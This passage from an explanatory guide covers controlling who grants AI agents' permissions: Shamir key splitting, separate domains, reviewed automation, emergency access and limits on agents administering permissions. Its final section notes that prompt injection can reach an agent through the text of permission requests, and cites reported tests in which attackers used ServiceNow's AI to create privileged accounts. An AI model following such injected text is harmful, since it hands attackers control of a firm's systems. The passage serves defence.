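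People who approve permission changes should tire less than the testers who approved Claude Code's commands, provided such changes are rare. A firm that sends one approver fifty permission changes a day will probably get the same results as Anthropic did.

### A key in five pieces

An intruder who takes over the approval software can ignore its rules. To guard against this, a firm can also divide the signing key so that nobody has a usable copy. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, describes eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet. This would take 462 ordinary locks and 252 keys for each scientist, whereas Shamir's method gives each person a single number.

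Suppose the secret is 12, and any three of five people should be able to recover it. The firm chooses two other numbers at random, here 5 and 2, and uses them to define a curve that starts at the secret:

q(x) = 12 + 5x + 2x²

Each holder gets one point on the curve:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece, q(x) | 19 | 30 | 45 | 64 | 87 |

Only one curve of this form passes through any three of these points, so any three holders can work out its starting value. The first three holders would calculate 3 × 19 − 3 × 30 + 45 = 12.

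The first two holders can't narrow down the secret at all. If the third piece is 45 the secret is 12, if it is 46 the secret is 13, and so on through every possible value. With ordinary arithmetic they could learn something about the secret, so Shamir uses remainders after division by a prime number. Real keys need a much larger prime, but 101 works for this example, and the pieces above stay the same because they are all smaller than 101.

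Now suppose each holder has a 1% chance of compromise and a 5% chance of being unavailable when the firm needs the key, independently of the others. A thief needs at least three pieces, and the probability of getting them is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001, or 0.001%.

The firm loses the use of the key if at least three holders are unavailable. The same calculation with 5% in place of 1% gives 0.12%. Other ways to share the key among five people improve one figure at the expense of the other:

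| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance that the key is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 5% |
| Five holders, each with a full copy | 4.9% | 0.00003% |
| Five holders, all of them needed | 0.00000001% | 22.6% |
| Five holders, any three needed | 0.001% | 0.12% |

Shared software can undo most of this improvement. Suppose each holder still has a 1% chance of compromise, but a tenth of that risk comes from a flaw in a program they all use. The chance of theft rises to about 0.1%, a hundred times the original figure. If each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, and a fifth of that comes from outages that affect everyone, the key is unavailable about 1.1% of the time instead of 0.12%.

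Shared management can be worse. If one administrator looks after all five holders' devices and has a 1% chance of compromise, the chance of theft is back to about 1%, as it would be with a single holder, and the firm still has the inconvenience of five. It should therefore keep the pieces on different kinds of device, under different managers.

The holders also have to combine the pieces to use them. Shamir describes a machine for signing company cheques that accepts any three executives' cards, rebuilds the key, signs and then destroys its copy. The machine contains no secrets between uses, but someone who tampered with it could keep the key the next time it was used. Later methods let the holders sign jointly without rebuilding the key.

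A thief might also collect one piece this year and two more next year. To guard against this, the firm can periodically draw a new curve that starts at the same secret and give everyone a new piece. Old and new pieces don't work together, so the thief would need three pieces from the same set.

Five people can't meet to sign every agent's credential, since the firm's 200 agents may need 10,000 a day. The firm could instead split a root key among them and use it once a month to approve a new key for the issuer. The issuer's key would still be in one place, but a thief could use it for a month at most.

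### Separate administrators for separate domains

A firm can also give each part of the business its own issuer, signing key and administrators. Suppose the firm divides its 1,000 resources into four domains of 250, and each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year, independently of the others:

| | One key | Four keys |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one theft | 1% | 3.9% |
| Resources exposed by each theft | 1,000 | 250 |
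| Expected exposure in a year | 10 resources | 10 resources |
| Chance that thieves get access to everything | 1% | 0.000001% |

Dividing the keys doesn't reduce the average loss, but it makes the worst loss extremely unlikely. This comparison assumes that four small teams protect their keys as well as one large team would. If each small team instead has a 2% chance of losing its key, the expected exposure doubles to 20 resources.

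The domains also have to remain separate in practice. Hugging Face's clusters were separate until one connector had administrator access to several of them. Microsoft ran its consumer and enterprise identity systems separately too, but its email service accepted keys from either.

### Changes through reviewed automation

An approved change can still go wrong if an administrator types it in by hand. In their talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) give the example of someone who means to shut down a service in a cluster that has no users. A typing error, or a command entered in the wrong window, shuts down the service in a live cluster instead.

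Google, in a description of its practice updated in June 2026, says it aims to make such changes through automation, restricted tools or audited emergency access. For a change to an agent's permissions, a process of this kind could work as follows:

1. An administrator edits the policy file in a system that keeps every earlier version.
2. A colleague reviews the edit.
3. A separate program signs the reviewed file.
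4. The automation installs it on a few machines, checks that they still work, and then gradually installs it on the rest.
5. Every enforcement point refuses a policy without a valid signature.

The automation needs access to every machine, so a bug or an intruder in it could disable them all at once. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend keeping policy signing separate from the automation, so that an intruder who controls the automation can't install their own policy. They also suggest limiting how fast changes spread with an independently written program, which a bug in the automation is unlikely to affect.

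For work that nobody has automated, Google's staff use "safe proxies", tools that run only a fixed set of commands. An engineer can check a service's memory use without approval but needs a colleague's approval to delete data. Staff who need broader access can request temporary membership of a role, usually for less than a day. Google also turns off crash dumps for its most sensitive services, which makes faults harder to diagnose but prevents the kind of leak that Microsoft suspected.

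These are Google's own claims, and the company gives no figures for how often the controls fail or how much time they take. It also allows exceptions and records them in a register. A small firm could easily keep its policies in a version-controlled file and require a review, but it may not have the engineers to build its own restricted tools.

### Sealed emergency access

A faulty policy can lock everyone out, including the people who approve changes. Engineers call access that bypasses the authorisation system "breakglass", after fire alarms that are set off by breaking a glass cover. Barrett and colleagues recommend limiting it to the team responsible for keeping services running, and allowing it only from a few rooms with extra physical security. The team should test it regularly and monitor every use.

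Google's most sensitive services normally require a colleague's approval even in an emergency, but Google keeps one form of access that a person can use alone in a lockout. It stores the keys for this access offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything typed while someone uses them.

Ana's firm could seal a similar key in a safe and use it like this:

1. Two people open the safe and record the reason.
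2. One of them logs in while the other watches.
3. The machine sends a record of the session to a log that neither of them controls and that works without the permission system.
4. They repair the fault, and the firm replaces the key and seals the new one.
5. Someone else reviews the session within a day or two.

Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can get around many session-recording tools, and that even a full transcript may be hard to follow. The second person in the room is therefore an important safeguard.

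People may also start using emergency access for ordinary work because it is quicker. At Google, teams typically review their own members' use of it, since a colleague is more likely than an outsider to notice that someone keeps opening a resource they don't need. Frequent use usually means the normal tools lack a feature people need, and adding that feature is the best way to keep emergency access rare.

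### The case for central control and the case against

Revocation is the strongest argument for a central permission system. When Priya leaves the firm, a central administrator can disable her account once, whereas if four domains manage access separately, four people have to remember to do it. If each has a 95% chance of doing it that day, there is a 19% chance that she can still log in to at least one domain the next morning.

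Central control also makes rules more consistent. Microsoft used several different programs to check tokens, which the Board says made correct checks harder and slowed the repair of the flaw. Barrett and colleagues describe how a shared authorisation library let Google add two-person approval to all its services with a single change. A central system can also show everything that one agent can access. With four separate systems, someone has to merge their records first, and may miss a dangerous combination of permissions split between two of them.

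The reach of a central permission system also makes its failures much worse. A flaw in a shared library affects every service that uses it, and one stolen key can open every mailbox. Dividing control among separate domains limits the worst loss but adds delay and work. A payroll agent that needs personnel records and the ledger has to get approval from two domains, whose policies may conflict. Personnel may require the agent to delete its working files after a day, while finance requires it to keep them for seven years.

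Granting access needs stricter control than revoking it, because a mistaken grant can expose data permanently, while a mistaken revocation interrupts work until someone reverses it. It therefore makes sense to let one central team revoke any agent's access immediately, but to require two people, one from the domain concerned, to grant more. An intruder in the central team could then halt the firm's agents, which would be serious, but could not use the agents' permissions to read the firm's data.

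### Writing, issuing, enforcing and auditing

A firm also doesn't have to give the same people control of every component. A large firm can divide the work among different teams:

| Job | Who might do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write policy | Each domain, within limits set for the whole firm | The finance team knows what a payroll agent needs |
| Issue credentials | One central service | One place to revoke them |
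| Enforce | Each mailbox, ledger or other resource | A forged or mistaken credential meets a second check |
| Audit | A separate team, with copies of the log outside the firm | The people whose actions it records can't edit it |

An intruder who takes over the issuer could create a credential that gives an agent access to the salary file. The file service would accept the credential if it checked only the signature, but would refuse it if it also checked its own policy, which doesn't list that agent. In guidance published in July 2026, Microsoft recommends this second check and advises services not to trust the program that coordinates the agents.

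Separating the jobs reduces the damage but does not eliminate it, because the intruder could still impersonate an agent that the policy lists. The auditors might notice that agent reading the file at an unusual time, or find a credential in use that matches no request.

Auditing can be divided between individual teams and a central group. Google leaves reviews of emergency access to each team but searches for intruders centrally, because an intruder may move between teams' systems.

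This separation gives no protection if one person administers the cloud account that hosts the issuer, the policies and the log, as is likely in a small firm. Such a firm could at least have its accountants or another outside company keep a copy of the log and one piece of the root key.

### Whether agents should administer permissions

An agent that can grant permissions can give itself or another agent any permission, as the role manager could in the earlier example. An organisation might still use an agent to review permission requests, because people would struggle to review 10,000 a day. If the agent also reads the reasons given for each request, anyone who can write a request can attempt a prompt injection. ISACA's opinion piece cites tests in 2025 in which attackers could use the AI in ServiceNow, a business software platform, to create privileged accounts and take full control of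 a customer's system.

Microsoft and ISACA both advise firms to require extra approval before an agent changes privileges. Microsoft also advises firms not to give agents broad owner or administrator roles just to get a trial working, and to practise disabling an agent and cancelling its credentials.

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). According to TechInformed, they tell organisations to start agents on low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before giving them more autonomy. By that standard, administering permissions should be one of the last jobs a firm gives to an agent.

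The risk depends on how much of the job the agent does:

| Task | Main risk | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Find unused permissions and propose changes | A misleading proposal | Allow it, with a person reviewing the proposals |
| Remove permissions | Legitimate work stops | Allow it for temporary permissions that people can easily restore |
| Grant temporary access within fixed limits | Many small grants add up | Use an ordinary program with fixed rules and a budget |
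| Grant access without limits, or change the limits | The agent becomes a superuser | Require two people |

An ordinary program can handle most of the 10,000 requests, because checking whether a request is within its limits takes no judgement. An agent could still help the people who set those limits, for example by listing every account that a proposed change would affect. It should not be able to approve the change, edit the list of approvers or use the signing key.
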